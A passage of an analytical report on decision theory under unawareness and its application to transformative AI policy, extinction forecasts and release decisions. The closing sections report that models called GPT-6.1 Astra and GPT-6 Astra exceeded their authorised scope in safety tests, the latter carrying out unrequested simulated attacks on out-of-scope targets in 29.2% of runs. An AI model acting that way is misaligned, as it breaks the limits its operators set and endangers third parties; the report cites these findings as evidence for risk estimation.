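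The estimates can be very rough. Suppose two funds both have a true average return of 0.5% a month, and their monthly returns typically stray from it by 5%. After ten years, the standard error of each estimated average is 5 / √120, or about 0.46%, which is almost as large as the true average. One fund will probably look much better than the other by luck, and Markowitz's method will put more money into it. An investor who splits her money equally avoids this mistake because she doesn't use the estimates.

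In 2009 DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal compared this equal split, known as 1/N, with 14 models on seven datasets. The models included Markowitz's method and several refinements designed to cope with estimation errors. When tested on months not used for their estimates, none was consistently better than the equal split. The researchers also calculated how much data Markowitz's method would need before it could be expected to outperform the equal split. With figures typical of the American stock market, it needed about 3,000 months for 25 assets and 6,000 months for 50, whereas investors typically use 120. Even if 3,000 months of prices were available, few people would want to base their estimates on them, because the companies and the economy would have changed completely over those 250 years.

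Critics have looked for something between full optimisation and no estimation. *Mitigating estimation risk in asset allocation* argues for models that use each asset's own volatility and ignore how the assets move together. For 25 assets, that means estimating 25 figures instead of 350, and volatility is much easier to estimate than average return. Others have questioned whether the choice of data determines which rule does better. Li studied this selection bias and found that Markowitz rules significantly outperformed the equal split in no more than 10% of data sets, and that most of the rules did significantly worse overall. So the case for the equal split doesn't seem to depend on the seven data sets of 2009, though it may not hold against every simple rival.

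The result doesn't refute Savage, though it is awkward for people who trust optimisation. An investor who maximises expected utility will choose the equal split if she dislikes risk and sees no reason to distinguish one asset from another. Swapping the assets in an unequal split makes it no better or worse for her, and averaging all the swapped versions gives equal shares with the same expected return and no more risk. The study is therefore evidence against particular ways of turning data into probabilities. It also doesn't involve possibilities that nobody had thought of, because the investor knows from the start which assets she can buy and what a return is.

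The comparison was possible only because portfolios produce a result every month, so good and bad luck partly cancel out over many years. Someone choosing between simple and elaborate methods for a pension fund can learn a lot from it. But a government that must decide once whether to attack will see only one outcome, and a bad method may get lucky. The success of 1/N gives the government no reason to think that a simple rule will do better than a careful analysis, and it isn't clear how an equal split would apply to a choice between war and peace.

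## 2008 to 2026: theories in which new possibilities can appear

Newton couldn't have listed relativity among his possibilities the way an investor can list her assets. Economists and philosophers call his condition unawareness, which is different from thinking a possibility unlikely. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson count a person as aware of a possibility if she could take it into account in the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Someone who forgets about her health when choosing a career is therefore unaware in their sense, as is someone who lacks the necessary concepts. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, the people who decided on it were not thinking about what burning imported coal would do to the climate. They arguably chose correctly, but without considering one of the best reasons for their choice.

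### Why Bayes's rule doesn't help

Bayes's rule can rule out states already under consideration, but it can't add new ones. It updates the probability of a hypothesis H on evidence E by multiplying P(H) by P(E | H) / P(E). If P(H) is zero, it stays at zero whatever the evidence. If nobody had thought of H, neither P(H) nor P(E | H) has a value, so the formula can't be applied.

A list of states can be inadequate in two ways. It can be too coarse, as when Alice treats "the car is unsound" as one state and later learns to distinguish a brake fault from a gearbox fault. This is a refinement, because her old list already covered the truth, as Savage's small worlds always do. A list can also omit the truth. If hers reads "sound, brake fault, gearbox fault" and the car has a cracked engine, no state on it is true, and she needs an expansion that adds the missing state.

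### When an incomplete list is good enough

Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, asked when a person's unawareness makes no difference to her choice. They describe the world by propositions that are either true or false. Nature settles some of them, such as whether a severe hurricane hits Galveston, and the person settles others, such as whether she buys flood insurance for her house in Houston. She considers only some of these propositions, while a fully aware observer considers them all. Her best choice is also part of the observer's best plan if two conditions hold:

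- *Independent beliefs.* Nature's propositions on her list are statistically independent of those missing from it.
- *Separable utility.* Total utility has the form u = u₁ + u₂ + k·u₁·u₂, where u₁ depends only on what she has considered, u₂ depends only on what she hasn't, and k is a constant. (The expressions 1 + k·u₁ and 1 + k·u₂ must stay positive.)

If k is zero, the two utilities are added together and the first condition is unnecessary. Grant and Quiggin's example with k = −1 is a person who cares only about her total money and whose attitude to a gamble doesn't depend on her wealth. Her utility for an amount c is 1 − exp(−αc), where α measures her dislike of risk.

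Suppose a flood has a 10% chance of costing this homeowner $100,000. With α = 1 and money counted in units of $100,000, she would pay up to about $15,900 for full insurance. She hasn't considered that she might lose her job, with the same probability and at the same cost. If the two risks are independent, insurance is still worth $15,900, because the job risk changes the calculation by the same factor whether or not she insures. But if the hurricane that floods her house would also close her employer, and nothing else would, insurance is worth about $33,500. She would then turn down a $20,000 policy that she would have bought if she had thought about her job.

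An insurance payment is worth more to someone who has just lost her job, just as Jones's sedan was worth more to him under inflation. Jones could discover the problem by thinking harder about inflation, but the homeowner can't check Grant and Quiggin's conditions because they concern propositions she has never considered. The result is therefore more useful to an adviser. If both conditions hold, telling her about the missing possibilities only gives her more to think about. Otherwise, it may improve her decision. Grant and Quiggin call the conditions "quite stringent".

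### Keeping the old ratios

Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for changing probabilities when someone discovers a new possibility. They construct states as in the choice that Aumann's husband had between two surgeons, where two possible outcomes gave four states. He could make three kinds of discovery:

- *A new consequence.* If he learns that his wife might partly recover, there are 3² = 9 states, of which four are old and five are new.
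- *A new act.* If a third surgeon becomes available, there are 2³ = 8 states, and each old state has split into two.
- *A new link.* He may learn that a surgeon can bring about an outcome he had thought impossible with that surgeon. Karni and Vierø give the example of French doctors in Panama who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. The water bred the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever. The doctors knew about both the bowls and the disease, but not that one could lead to the other.

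Karni and Vierø assume that the person maximises expected utility before and after the discovery, and that the discovery doesn't change how she ranks lotteries over familiar consequences. When the discovery is a new consequence, they add an assumption called awareness consistency: if two acts have the same outcome in every new state, she must rank them as she did before. This is much like the sure-thing principle, applied across a change in the list of states. The new states contribute equally to both acts, so the ranking depends only on the old states. For it to match the old ranking for every pair of acts, the new probabilities of the old states must equal their old probabilities multiplied by a common factor.

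Suppose a person gives state A probability 0.6 and state B probability 0.4, then discovers a state C and gives it probability 0.2. That leaves 0.8 for the old states, so A gets 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and B gets 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. A is still 1.5 times as likely as B. If she later rules C out, Bayes's rule divides both figures by 0.8 and restores 0.6 and 0.4, which explains the name "reverse Bayesianism".

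The theory does not determine the 0.2. This matters when choosing between a project worth 10 utiles in A, −5 in B and −20 in C, and doing nothing, which is worth 0 in every state.

| Probability of C | Probability of A | Probability of B | Expected utility of the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| not yet considered | 0.60 | 0.40 | 4.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.32 | −0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −8.0 |

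The project is worth doing only if the probability of C is below 1/6, and the person has to find that probability by some means outside the theory.

Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't say what the prior should be either. Savage derives the prior from a person's choices, and Karni and Vierø would derive the probability of C from her choices among acts in the larger problem. The two theories are alike in this respect, but anyone who shares the doubts of Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler about ungrounded priors will doubt the probability of C even more, because the person has only just thought of C.

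The ratios are also open to dispute. The husband might hear of partial recovery from a nurse who says it is common among surgeon B's patients. He has then learned something about B as well as a new outcome, and may reasonably change his mind about which surgeon is more likely to save his wife. Karni and Vierø could reply that he should first add the outcome, keeping the old ratios, and then apply Bayes's rule to her remark about B. That works if he can say how likely her remark was in each state, but he may find that the news has changed how he thinks about the whole operation. Steele and Stefánsson reject preserving the old ratios as a general requirement, and accept that becoming aware of something can change a person's beliefs radically and unpredictably.

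A discovery can also eliminate old states. In Newton's physics, light from a moving torch should travel faster than light from a stationary one. Physicists found that it doesn't, so they had to abandon that expectation as well as consider a new one. The 2013 theorem on new consequences assumes that every old state remains possible. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extended it to discoveries that rule out some old states.

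### Bounds from the old probabilities

Binmore (2015), in *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory*, describes how someone might find upper and lower probabilities just after a surprise, when she has recognised new events but not had time to form opinions about them. She can use only the probabilities of the old events. The lower probability of a new event is the probability of the largest old event inside it, and its upper probability is that of the smallest old event that contains it.

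His example is a blind anthropologist from Mars at a roulette table where players bet only on low numbers (1 to 18) or high ones (19 to 36). She hears chips change hands only after the croupier calls "low" or "high", so she ignores everything else he says, and she eventually assigns each a probability of 1/2. Then a new player starts betting on odd and even. The event "low and odd" has a lower probability of 0, because it contains no old event except the impossible one, and an upper probability of 1/2, because it lies inside "low". For "odd", the lower and upper probabilities are 0 and 1.

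To choose between bets, she needs a single figure for each event, so Binmore takes a weighted average of the two bounds. With equal weights, "odd" gets 1/2 and "low and odd" gets 1/4. These figures are not probabilities in general, because they may not add up to 1. If she distinguished all 36 numbers, each would have bounds of 0 and 1/2 and an average of 1/4, and the 36 averages would add up to 9.

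In Ellsberg's urn, with 10 red balls and 20 that are black or white, the old events are "red" and "not red". White lies inside "not red" and contains neither old event, so its probability has a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 2/3. Binmore also considers the geometric mean of the two bounds, which is the square root of their product.

| Bet wins on | Lower | Upper | Arithmetic average | Geometric mean |
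|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| White | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Black or white | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Red or white | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.58 |

With the arithmetic average, a person is indifferent between red and white, and between "black or white" and "red or white". With the geometric mean, she strictly prefers the first bet in each pair, as Ellsberg predicted most people would.

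Binmore argues for equal weights with a bet that wins if a fair coin lands heads, where the colour of a ball determines which of two coins counts. The chance of winning is 1/2 whether or not the ball is white, so the bet should be worth the same as an ordinary coin toss. Among weighted arithmetic averages, only the equal one gives this result, and the geometric mean undervalues the bet. In 2015 Binmore concluded that only the equal average met all his requirements. In 2017 he found the geometric mean more attractive, because it has ambiguity aversion built in and lets people update upper and lower probabilities by Bayes's rule. I find the coin argument hard to give up. The geometric mean also makes a bet on a new event worthless, however likely the event may be, unless the event contains an old event of positive probability.

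Binmore's method deals with refinements. If state A has probability 0.6 and splits into two parts, the bounds for each part are 0 and 0.6. Karni and Vierø would also keep A at 0.6, and in both theories the old beliefs don't determine how that probability is divided. Binmore's bounds don't help with Alice's cracked engine, because the probabilities of the three states on her list already sum to 1.

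A person might also keep her old list until she has to change it. Huttegger (2017), in *Inductive Learning in Small and Large Worlds*, gives this approach a qualified defence. He argues that someone with only fragmentary knowledge of a situation can still apply Bayesian methods to the information she has, and he develops the idea for two rules of inductive learning. But he adds that a rule that works well within that information may not be rational in a larger context. For example, the Martian learned the frequency of low numbers well, but this would not have helped her if the wheel had favoured odd ones.

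### "Something else"

These theories mostly concern what to do after a discovery. Steele and Stefánsson ask whether a person can allow for discoveries in advance. She can't predict what she will become aware of, because she would then already be aware of it. But people do learn to recognise situations in which they have probably missed something. In the 1920s, Australians released a moth to eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. The moth controlled the cactus, but some other species that Australians introduced to control pests caused serious trouble. A conservationist who knows this history can expect a new release to have consequences she hasn't thought of. Steele and Stefánsson argue that such expectations affect beliefs and preferences in fairly predictable ways, and that the standard Bayesian model can include them without radical change.

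One simple way to include unforeseen possibilities is to add a catch-all state, "something else", which makes the list of states complete by definition. The person who gave A a probability of 0.48 and B 0.32 could reserve the other 0.2 for this state before hearing of C. When she discovers C, she splits the catch-all state, perhaps moving 0.05 from it to C and leaving the probabilities of A and B unchanged.

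The catch-all is harder to use with Bayes's rule, which requires the probability of the evidence given each state. Alice can estimate how likely a grinding noise is if the gearbox is faulty, but not how likely it is if the cause is something she has never thought of.

The objection from utility is more serious. An expected utility calculation needs a value for each act in each state, and nobody knows what the acts would lead to in a state defined only as "something else". DiGiovanni's summary of the debate in *Cluelessness* (2026) argues that any precise value for a catch-all outcome would be arbitrary. Savage's method doesn't supply a non-arbitrary value either. He ranks consequences by comparing constant acts, which give the same consequence in every state, and it would be very odd to compare an act that always gives a holiday with one that always gives something you can't imagine.

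Karni and Vierø (2016) extend their theory to people who expect to discover unknown consequences. They represent these people's choices by a belief about how likely discovery is and a utility for consequences that are unimaginable and may not exist. This shows that a person can behave consistently as if she had a value for the unknown, but not which value she should have. If she is timid, the value may reflect only her timidity.

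She may not need the whole value, though. Return to the project that is worth 10 in A and −5 in B, and let the catch-all take 0.2 in place of C. If the project is worth u in the catch-all state and doing nothing is worth v, the project's advantage is

10 × 0.48 − 5 × 0.32 + 0.2 × (u − v) = 3.2 + 0.2 × (u − v).

Only the difference between u and v matters. If she has reason to think that the two acts would do equally well in unforeseen events, she can ignore those events, as the sure-thing principle allows. The project is a mistake only if, in the catch-all state, it yields on average over 16 utiles less than doing nothing.

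Past surprises might help her judge whether that is likely. If an agency has released 20 species and 4 releases had consequences that nobody had listed, 0.2 is a reasonable first estimate for the catch-all. If the agency also recorded the damage, and those 4 releases were on average 10 utiles worse than doing nothing, the project's advantage falls from 3.2 to 1.2 and it is still worth doing. The agency can make these estimates without knowing what the next surprise will be. Grant and Quiggin likewise think that induction can justify a person's belief that she has missed something, though she can't be certain of it. She might then use several priors, or supplement expected utility with a rule of thumb such as the precautionary principle.

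This reply works well for familiar kinds of decisions. It is weaker when the record is short, because a single disaster among the next few releases could reverse the average. The record also contains only the surprises that people have noticed. In 1904, a careful engineer counting the unforeseen effects of coal would have found smoke, accidents and ruined lungs, but missed the warming that was already under way. One of Steele and Stefánsson's present-day examples is storing captured carbon underground for long periods. The history of new technology suggests that this too could have consequences nobody has thought of, but it is a much poorer guide to their size.

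### Altruists and the unknown

DiGiovanni's essays apply these doubts to people who want to do the most good for everyone, wherever and whenever they live. Such people need to compare the total consequences of their acts, including consequences in the far future. His argument has three premises:

1. To prefer one act to another on these grounds, we need some reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the possible consequences, would judge it better.
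2. If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we can't say how that idealised self would compare the acts.
3. Our understanding of the total consequences of any two acts is that coarse, because there is so much we haven't thought of.

He concludes that impartial altruism gives us no justification for preferring any act to any other, even when one is an attempt to reduce the risks from AI. Other reasons for acting remain, such as honesty and compassion.

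DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, replaces the single expected utility with a range. He calculates an act's expected value under every plausible way of filling in the outcomes we understand poorly, and compares two acts only if one is at least as good as the other under all of them. This is close to the unanimity rule that Gilboa et al. used for objectively rational choice. If u − v for the project could plausibly be anything from −50 to 50, the project's advantage runs from −6.8 to 13.2, and the two acts are incomparable. Gilboa et al. would then let the person choose by the worst case. DiGiovanni doesn't think combining the range into one figure would justify a preference.

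A common objection is that the unknown good and bad effects cancel out, since we have no idea which way they point. DiGiovanni replies that ignorance of the direction doesn't make the two sides exactly equal, and that discovering a new effect would upset the balance. The second point seems weak, because someone can expect a coin to land heads half the time and still change her mind when she learns that it is bent. The first is better. Treating the unknown effects as balanced again assigns equal probabilities under ignorance, and the cydophines example showed how much such probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities.

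Others dispute the first premise. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* points out that the premise concerns what a better-informed evaluator would conclude, and that we may be able to reach the same conclusion indirectly. Patients do this when they trust a doctor's advice without knowing her reasons. But they trust doctors because other patients have recovered, and nobody has a comparable record of predicting all the consequences of an act.

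The objection I find most troubling for DiGiovanni is that everyday decisions also involve unawareness, yet we don't suspend judgment about them. He answers that we can trust our comparisons when we understand the relevant mechanisms well and have often succeeded in similar cases. We have neither advantage when judging the total consequences of our acts, and people who have tried to work them out keep finding considerations that reverse their earlier conclusions. This distinction is principled, but it is one of degree. An agency that has made 20 releases understands something about moths and has some record of success. DiGiovanni's test is whether the answer depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details, and the agency must still decide which choices are arbitrary in order to apply it.

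## Whether decisions about transformative AI meet the theory's conditions

DiGiovanni's doubts apply to AI only because they apply to every attempt to do good on the largest scale. Other writers think something specific to AI puts it beyond ordinary decision theory. They mostly mean transformative AI, which is AI that could change society or the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) defines it more narrowly, as AI that outperforms humans in all economically valuable tasks.

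### Who has applied the restriction to AI

Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, applied Savage's idea of small worlds to AI systems themselves. Designers usually build a system to maximise the expected value of some measure of success, such as a reward or the share of images it labels correctly. Naudé inferred that these systems are confined to small worlds, such as running a search engine or a chatbot, and therefore saw no urgent problem in keeping their goals in line with human interests. But a person or a machine can follow Savage's theory in a world too large for it and choose badly, so the theory's limits don't confine AI systems to small worlds. Naudé's picture of AI as narrow is also out of date. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), described a model called GPT-6.1 Astra that did not reliably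 stay within its authorised scope.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, describe a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm coming. An AI tool correctly tells her that the left path is shorter. She takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Researchers who study such tools mostly ask whether people trust the tools as much as they should. Benk and Sokol accept that question for small-world problems, but the hiker also had to decide whether to wait, turn back or ask someone else, and the tool may even change what she wants. Like Binmore, they misread Savage as having ridiculed the use of expected utility in such ill-defined situations. Their point doesn't depend on that reading, because a tool can give bad advice by correctly answering the wrong question.

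Writers on AI policy have relied more on Frank Knight, the economist who in 1921 described uncertainty where people can list the possible events but can't give them probabilities. In the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the Australian politician and economist Andrew Leigh says he thinks Knightian uncertainty makes expected values harder to apply to extinction, partly because some of the gravest dangers may still be unknown, but he would keep cost-benefit analysis. In *Dark Speculation* (2025), Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues argue that frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) goes beyond Knight's case because nobody can list all the possible events.

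None of these works checks a decision about AI policy against the theory's conditions one by one. The check below is this report's inference from Savage and his critics, as are any worked numbers without a cited source. A decision can fail the conditions in four ways: there may be too many plans to examine, the list of possibilities may be incomplete, there may be no grounds for a prior, or the value of the prizes may depend on which event occurs.

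### Where a probability of extinction could come from

The lack of grounds for assigning probabilities has caused the most debate. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by induction, deduction or personal judgement, and that all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

Induction needs a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to the one in question. A car insurer can use past accidents among drivers in the same city. People estimating the risk of extinction from AI have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

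Deduction needs a reliable model. Astronomers have one for asteroids, because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and can use the relationship between an impact's energy and its frequency to estimate how often larger ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the skies and ruin agriculture. For AI, some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level system would need by comparing it with the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these assumptions much shakier than the ones about asteroids, and the comparison doesn't address loss of control.

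That leaves personal judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events, spent months trying to persuade one another. They gave these probabilities that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
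| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

Few of the participants changed their minds. Outside the tournament, opinions differ even more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the prominent AI researchers Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a forecaster's track record gives little reason to trust their estimates of small probabilities. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event they forecast, but one never reports a figure below 1%. They forecast different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under the logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts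 to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster scores better. It would take about a trillion under the Brier score, which uses squared errors.

These figures are so high because the forecasters answer different questions, so luck with ordinary events outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, their scores differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, and roughly 1,000 such questions are enough under either score. About five of those events should happen, whereas the cautious forecaster's forecasts imply ten. Scoring can therefore detect the exaggeration of small risks, but a thousand questions about earthquakes or bank failures would not show that anyone is good at judging the risk of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on the missing reference class, and the scoring arithmetic adds little to it.

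### How far this agrees with the case against arbitrary priors

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler argued that a decision is arbitrary if it depends on a prior that neither data nor reasoning singles out. Narayanan and Kapoor require much the same kind of grounds, but only from governments. They argue that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, so it shouldn't rely on a controversial estimate that reasonable people can reject. Companies and private individuals may use the forecasts if they find them helpful. They also call their objection empirical. They don't object in principle to giving a unique event a probability, and they allow that better grounds for this one could turn up.

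Häggström (2021) takes the opposite view in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He holds that rationality requires people to model uncertainty with probabilities, and puts the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at around 10%. The works he cites in support include one from 2009 by Gilboa, who that year published, with two co-authors, the article arguing that it isn't always rational to satisfy Savage's axioms.

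A more practical reply is that governments have to choose anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI to the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned against the launch without large statistical trials. Risk managers routinely work with imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from expert opinion, and they have no alternative when doing nothing is itself one of the options. Governments do have to choose, but the comparison makes AI forecasts seem better supported than they are, because the *Challenger* engineers could examine damaged seals from earlier flights.

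Readers of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised two further problems. The first is that uncertainty about the risk also weakens the essay's case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development, and add that such restrictions are likely to increase the risk of extinction. But if nobody can justify an estimate of the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident about how restrictions would change it. Their other recommendation, to adopt policies that make sense across a range of estimates, follows much better from their argument, provided the range includes high estimates as well as low ones.

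Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. This resembles the defaults, such as staying at peace, that Gilboa and his co-authors allow when the evidence doesn't settle a question. But someone has to choose the default. Regulators keep a new drug off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe, and a government could treat a new AI model the same way.

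The other reader objected that a government can't infer from a single probability of extinction what effect any policy would have. Suppose a forecaster gives 10%, and thinks governments are as likely to slow AI development as not. The 10% could be an average of 5% with slowing and 15% without, in which case slowing reduces the risk, or of 15% with slowing and 5% without, in which case slowing increases it. For asteroids, one can first estimate the risk if nobody intervenes. The reader doubted that AI has any such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making a good product.

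This is the difficulty that Savage discussed with Drèze. The states have to specify what would happen under each policy, and the usual surveys don't ask about that. Survey answers also depend somewhat on wording. The lecture that the Australian Treasury published reports that Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment in three ways. The share of respondents who gave a probability above 10% was 41%, 47% or 51%, depending on the question.

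### What the 2026 forecasts are about

Forecasts made in 2026 also differ widely, partly because they answer different questions. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) demandingly, as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Someone who adopted both of the experts' medians would put the probability of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

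The Decoder, in *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (May 2026), reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a probability of about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028 for an AI system that builds its own successor with no human involvement. His timeline seems much shorter than the panel's, but both could be right, since a system might build its own successor years before it could do every lawyer's or manager's job.

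Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project estimated a different quantity in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026). They put the doubling time for the length of tasks that AI can complete at 4 to 4.5 months. If the trend lasted three years, AI could complete tasks 512 times as long at the faster rate and 256 times as long at the slower one. Deriving a date for AGI from either rate requires a judgement about how long a task has to be before it amounts to a job.

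Unlike forecasts of extinction, these are forecasts that people can check. By the end of 2028 everyone should know whether Clark's system exists. Narayanan and Kapoor welcome forecasts of milestones for this reason, though they warn that a milestone precise enough to check may matter little for policy. When they wrote, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure because the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They didn't think that passing exams showed whether AI could replace workers, let alone whether it was dangerous.

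People can find better grounds for a probability by narrowing the event, but the decision may not depend on the narrower event. This is Savage's unsolved problem of how to choose a small world. A government deciding whether to slow AI development can have fairly good grounds for a probability about AI's exam results, much weaker grounds for one about AI designing its successor, and almost none for one about what happens after that.

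### Bets on extinction

Savage would have looked for a person's probability in her choices, though *How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?* (2012) points out that his model doesn't explain where that probability comes from. Observing behaviour doesn't help with extinction either, because the probability her bets reveal also depends on what the prize is worth to her. According to Savage's formula, this revealed probability Q is her own probability P multiplied by the prize's worth if the event happens and divided by the prize's average worth.

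Suppose Alice can buy a ticket that pays $1,000 if AI causes human extinction. The money would then be worth nothing to her, so Q is 0 whatever P is. She won't pay anything for the ticket, whether she thinks the chance of extinction is 1% or 99%. An observer who relied on her bets would conclude that she thinks extinction is virtually impossible.

A prize might keep some of its worth, perhaps because the winner receives it early and has a little time to enjoy it. Say it is worth 1 utile if extinction follows and 10 otherwise. If Alice's probability of extinction is 0.1, then

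Q = (1 × 0.1) / (1 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9) = 0.1 / 9.1 ≈ 0.011.

She thinks the chance is one in ten but bets as if it were about one in ninety. If P were 0.5, Q would be 0.09, which is one minus the 0.91 suggested by the bets of the husband in Aumann's example.

We can learn a little more from a loan, because the pessimist gets her money first. Suppose Alice borrows $100 for 25 years and would normally accept 3% interest, and so repay $209. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that nobody will be left to collect, she should be willing to promise up to about $233. But she would promise the same amount if she simply wanted the money badly enough to pay 3.4% interest. A lender who doesn't already know how much she minds waiting can't tell which reason explains her offer.

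Wagers and market prices are thus poor evidence of what people believe about extinction, and a calm stock market doesn't show that investors think the risk is small. But this is no reason to doubt what people say they believe. If Alice reports a probability of 10%, the formula doesn't imply that she really believes 1.1%, though she may still lack good grounds for her estimate.

Scoring rules are affected only when forecasters are paid for their scores. As a measure of accuracy, a score doesn't depend on what the forecaster can buy with it. But suppose Alice believes the probability of extinction is 10%, and a tournament will pay her in proportion to her score once the outcome is known. If each dollar is worth a tenth as much to her if extinction follows, she maximises the expected value of the payment to her by reporting 1.1%. The organisers of the 2022 tournament instead rewarded people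 for predicting one another's forecasts. This avoids having to wait for the outcome and removes the distortion, though it may also reward conformity. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that the 2022 medians will anchor future forecasts, which may then converge without new evidence.

Of the four difficulties, prizes whose worth depends on the event are the least troublesome for a policy analyst, because she doesn't have to infer anyone's beliefs from bets. She can assign one value to economic growth if humanity survives and another if it doesn't, as Jeffrey's theory allows.

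### Too many plans, and harms nobody has listed

The number of plans grows as quickly in AI policy as in chess. Suppose a government reviews its rules every three months and can tighten them, loosen them or leave them alone. Between reviews it receives one of four kinds of news. A plan for four reviews must cover 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 situations, so there are 3⁸⁵ plans, or about 3.6 × 10⁴⁰. But if the government chooses what to do in each situation separately, as the sure-thing principle allows, the eight reviews in two years involve only 21,845 situations, which a computer could work through in moments.

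The plan is manageable because it reduces everything that might happen in three months to four kinds of news. A detailed plan would have to include what rival governments and companies might do and what each new model could do, and the models would change before anyone finished it.

Harms that nobody has thought of are a worse problem, because more computing power doesn't add them to the list of possible outcomes. Carpenter and colleagues contrast frontier AI with medicine. A new drug may damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage looks like and how to test for it, so the main question is how likely it is at a given dose. If an AI system helped someone make a biological weapon, it isn't clear what the weapon would be, how the attacker would use it or how much damage it would do. Carpenter and colleagues add that people tend to infer future dangers only from past ones, a habit they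 call the Lucretius problem.

People can still think of some of the events they have missed. Carpenter and colleagues sort events into those nobody has imagined, those someone has imagined but nobody has seen, and those that have already happened. As an example of the second group, they describe how the US government asked terrorism insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium across Atlanta. The government specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. No such attack had happened, but an insurer can make an estimate with that much detail. However, nobody can tell how many unimagined events remain after an exercise like this.

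As with the catch-all state, unimagined events affect a choice only if they would make one act better or worse than another. When a developer decides whether to release a model, most of the unforeseen harms would come from releasing it, so a cautious developer has some idea which option they count against. When a government decides whether to slow AI development, either option could have large unforeseen effects.

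### Three decisions of 2026

According to Reuters, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, after internal tests. A developer can test a model many times and record how often it behaves in a given way. The Next Web reported such frequencies for an earlier model in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested, on simulated targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%. These frequencies don't carry over directly to public use, where the safeguards are on and users have other aims, but they give some basis for assigning probabilities, and nobody has evidence of this kind for extinction.

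The developer may not need an exact probability either. Suppose releasing a model is worth 10 utiles if all goes well and −200 if it causes a serious incident, while holding it back is worth 0. Release is the better choice only if the probability of an incident is below 10/210, or about 4.8%. If the testers' estimates range from 10% to 30%, their disagreement doesn't affect the decision, because holding the model back is better on every estimate. If they range from 1% to 10%, the decision depends on the choice of prior.

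Illinois's SB 315 raises the question of whether to require annual audits of AI developers. A legislature can estimate what audits cost from audits in other industries, and after a few years it will have a record of what they found. It can decide how to respond to findings as they come in. Nobody knows how much audits would reduce the chance of a catastrophe, but the case for them may not depend on that. If they catch enough ordinary faults to be worth their cost, they meet Narayanan and Kapoor's test of being helpful even if the risk of extinction is negligible. However, auditors will tend to look for problems that somebody has already thought of.

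Slowing frontier development is much harder to analyse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress. There is no series of similar slowdowns to learn from, and people disagree even about whether a slowdown would help or do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. Leigh, in the lecture from the Australian Treasury, thinks it could be very valuable to slow the process by which AI systems help to build better ones.

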